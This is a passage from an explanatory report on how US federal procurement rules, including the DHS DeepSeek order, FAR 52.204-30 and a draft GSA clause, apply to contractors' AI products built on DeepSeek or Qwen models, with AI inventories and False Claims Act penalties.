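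A contracting officer can also tell contractors about an order directly, as GSA did after the order against Acronis. A contractor may ask for a waiver for a particular contract.

A contractor that checks SAM.gov every three months can miss a new order for nearly that long. DHS published the DeepSeek order on 20 October 2026. A contractor that had checked the day before might not look again until 19 January 2027. If it discovered a DeepSeek model that day, its first report would be due on 22 January. Agencies, by contrast, had to remove DeepSeek's products "immediately".

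A reasonable inquiry requires the contractor to look only for information it already has, and does not require an audit. If the contractor never asked its supplier which model a product runs, its files may not contain the answer. The GSA clause requires more, because "best efforts" at vetting would normally include asking the supplier.

The rules also do not define what it means to use a product "in performance of a contract". Suppose a consultant runs R1 on an office server to summarize articles, and one summary helps with a report for the Labor Department. Roberts and colleagues say contractors have to guess whether this kind of use counts.

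### Whether the DeepSeek order binds contractors automatically

The DeepSeek order is addressed to agencies. It binds contractors through their contracts, and its effect depends on when the agency invited bids.

For new civilian contracts, FAR 52.204-30 applies the DHS orders that were on SAM.gov when the agency invited bids. If the DeepSeek order was among them, the contractor may not supply or use DeepSeek's products on the contract. In an older contract, the prohibition takes effect only once the contracting officer adds the order. The duty to inquire and report applies even before that change, so a contractor may have to report a product that its contract does not yet prohibit.

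Contracts put out to bid in August or September 2026 are awkward because the order already existed but bidders could not see it. An agency that wants the ban to apply to these contracts would be wise to add it explicitly.

Pentagon contracts follow orders from the Secretary of Defense instead, although section 1532 of the 2026 defence act already bans DeepSeek in them. The government is also rewriting the FAR, so the clause may have a new number in recent contracts. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) directs Pentagon contracting officers to use a rewritten part on supply-chain security instead of the old text. A contractor must follow the version in its own contract.

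### Two products under every rule

An American vendor might offer the government two products. One is a coding assistant that runs on a version of Alibaba's Qwen that the vendor has fine-tuned. The other is a document summarizer that runs on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. The vendor hosts both models in the United States, so neither product sends prompts to China.

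| Rule | Coding assistant built on Qwen | Summarizer built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532: Pentagon and its contractors | Allowed, unless the Secretary of Defense has issued guidance that covers it | Prohibited, because DeepSeek developed the model |
| Section 6604: intelligence agencies' national security systems | Not covered | Unclear, because the text covers DeepSeek's app and successor apps or services |
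| DHS order: civilian agencies | Not covered, unless the vendor or Alibaba used DeepSeek's models or code to make it | Prohibited |
| FAR 52.204-30: contractors | Nothing to report, with the same exception | Report it |
| GSA clause: AI bought on contracts that include it | Depends on whether Alibaba counts as under Chinese government control, and on whether the rule is a ban or a preference | The same questions about DeepSeek |
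| Pentagon ban on buying listed Chinese military companies' products indirectly, from 30 June 2027 | May depend on whether Qwen counts as a component, since components are exempt | Section 1532 already prohibits it |
| Texas list: state agencies | Unclear, because the list names Alibaba but an American company altered and sells the model | Almost certainly prohibited |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill (pending) | Covered as a derivative if Alibaba is listed | Covered if DeepSeek is listed |
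| No Adversarial AI Act (pending) | Agencies would consider excluding it if the AI were listed | The same |

The rules that name DeepSeek are much stricter on the summarizer than on the coding assistant, although an American company did most of the summarizer's training. Meta trained Llama on more than 15 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek's dataset for the distilled models had about 4.3 billion, or 0.03% as many. A test that compares weights would correctly identify Meta's model as the summarizer's parent. Most of the coding assistant's abilities come from Alibaba, but the DeepSeek order does not mention Alibaba.

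Token counts aren't enough to determine which product is riskier. DeepSeek's small dataset changed how Llama reasoned, and CrowdStrike found R1's political biases in the resulting model, which is a good reason to test the summarizer carefully. But the coding assistant isn't necessarily safer, because Alibaba controlled a much larger share of its training.

The DHS order does not prohibit the coding assistant, but whether a civilian agency can buy it could depend on which contract the agency uses. If GSA's final clause bans models from companies under Chinese influence, the agency could not buy the assistant on a GSA contract that includes the clause. It might still be able to buy it through a contract of its own, though the risk from the weights would be the same.

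The GSA clause and FAR 52.204-30 also differ on internal use. If the vendor's own staff use the summarizer to prepare a report for a civilian agency, the GSA clause generally does not apply, because the agency neither receives the tool nor has access to it. FAR 52.204-30 could still require the vendor to report the tool.

### What the vendor cannot find out

Some of these answers depend on facts the vendor cannot obtain. Alibaba has not published all of Qwen's training data, so the vendor cannot tell whether the data includes R1's outputs. If it does, someone could argue that the coding assistant was "developed using DeepSeek implementations", even though neither the vendor nor its customer ran a DeepSeek model. Comparing the two models' weights would not reveal distillation either.

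Alibaba's relationship with the Chinese government is a separate problem. The June draft pointed contractors to a Commerce Department rule that lists adversary governments, including China's, but the list doesn't specify how much influence a government must have over a company for the company to fail the test. Letson and colleagues advise contractors that use foreign components to make and document their own risk assessment. Two careful vendors could reach opposite conclusions from the same public information about Alibaba, while an intelligence agency might know something that would settle the question. GSA could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing a list of developers that fail the test, though it would soon go out of date, as other lists have.

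A second vendor that resells either product under its own brand may not even know which model it contains.

### What an AI inventory would record

The "AI bill of materials" that the House committees' chairmen recommended, an inventory of AI components, would help with the last of these problems. It is the AI version of a software bill of materials, which lists a program's parts so that its owner can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for these lists, already have fields for AI models and datasets. The June draft of the GSA clause would have required part of this inventory, namely the names of the models and the companies behind them.

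An inventory for the coding assistant might look like this:

| Entry | What the vendor would write | What it helps the buyer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version and file hash | The vendor's own model name, release number and hash | Whether the product has changed since the agency approved it |
| Base model and developer | Qwen, Alibaba | Whether rules on Alibaba or China apply |
| Later changes | Fine-tuned by the vendor, then compressed | Why the hash does not match any file from Alibaba |
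| Other models' answers used in training | None by the vendor; unknown for Alibaba | Whether rules on distilled models apply |
| Software that runs the model | vLLM, including DeepSeek's free code libraries | Whether a literal reading of the DHS order applies |
| Host | An American cloud company, at a named site | Who can read the prompts |

The fourth entry is the weakest. The vendor can vouch for its own fine-tuning but has to write "unknown" for the base model's data. This answer would be common because few developers publish their data. Requiring a more definite answer would encourage vendors to guess. A better form would let them distinguish between what they know, what a supplier has told them, and what nobody has disclosed.

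Inventories can also conflict with trade secrets. The June draft said contractors did not have to reveal source code, weights or trade secrets. Naming the base model would rarely reveal much of commercial value, though Anysphere did not at first disclose which base model Composer 2 used. A full account of the training data could reveal much more to competitors. An agency could accept that account in confidence, or have an independent auditor check it.

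### The penalties for a false certification

Under a companion clause, FAR 52.204-29, a bidder that submits an offer is stating that it has made a reasonable inquiry and will not supply or use any banned product except those it discloses. If the bidder lies about what its product contains, it can lose the contract, and the government can also sue it under the False Claims Act.

Under the Act, the government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim for payment, which was between $14,308 and $28,619 at 2025 rates. Each invoice can count as a separate claim. Suppose the vendor of the summarizer renames the DeepSeek model, states that its product contains no DeepSeek AI, and sends a civilian agency 24 monthly invoices totaling $2 million.

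| If the court puts the government's loss at | Three times the loss | Penalties for 24 invoices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full price, $2 million | $6 million | $343,000 to $687,000 | $6.3 million to $6.7 million |
| The cost of removing the software, say $50,000 | $150,000 | $343,000 to $687,000 | $493,000 to $837,000 |

The vendor would argue for the smaller loss because the agency got a working summarizer. The government would answer that it would never have paid for a product it had ordered its agencies to remove.

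An honest mistake does not violate the Act, because the government must show that the vendor knew the statement was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or acted with reckless disregard for the truth. A reseller would have a good defence if it asked its supplier in writing and received a false answer, but not if it ignored an engineer's warning that the model's outputs identified it as DeepSeek. Records of the inquiry are therefore useful even when it finds nothing.

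The government must also show that the false statement was material, meaning that it could have influenced the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that calling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself prove that a violation is material. If officials know about a violation and keep paying, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material. An agency that kept paying for a DeepSeek product for months after the vendor disclosed the model's origin would find it hard to claim later that the origin was material.

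Vague rules give vendors only limited protection. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that courts must look at what a company actually believed when it made its claim. Suppose the coding assistant's vendor concluded in an internal email that the DHS order covered its product, because the product ran on DeepSeek's code libraries, but certified compliance anyway. It could not escape liability just because its lawyers later thought of a narrower reading. It would be safer for the vendor to ask the contracting officer before signing or to disclose the libraries in its offer.

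Employees have a financial reason to report a false statement. A whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf usually receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. In 2025 Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought part of Raytheon's business, agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements on defence contracts. The former employee who brought the case received about $1.5 million.

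The government can also bar a dishonest contractor from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. For a company that depends on government work, a ban could cost more than any fine. A deliberate false statement to an agency is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

If GSA ends an order because of the contractor's breach, the clause may require the contractor to pay the cost of taking the AI out of use, up to 25% of the order's value. The June draft let each contracting officer set the percentage.
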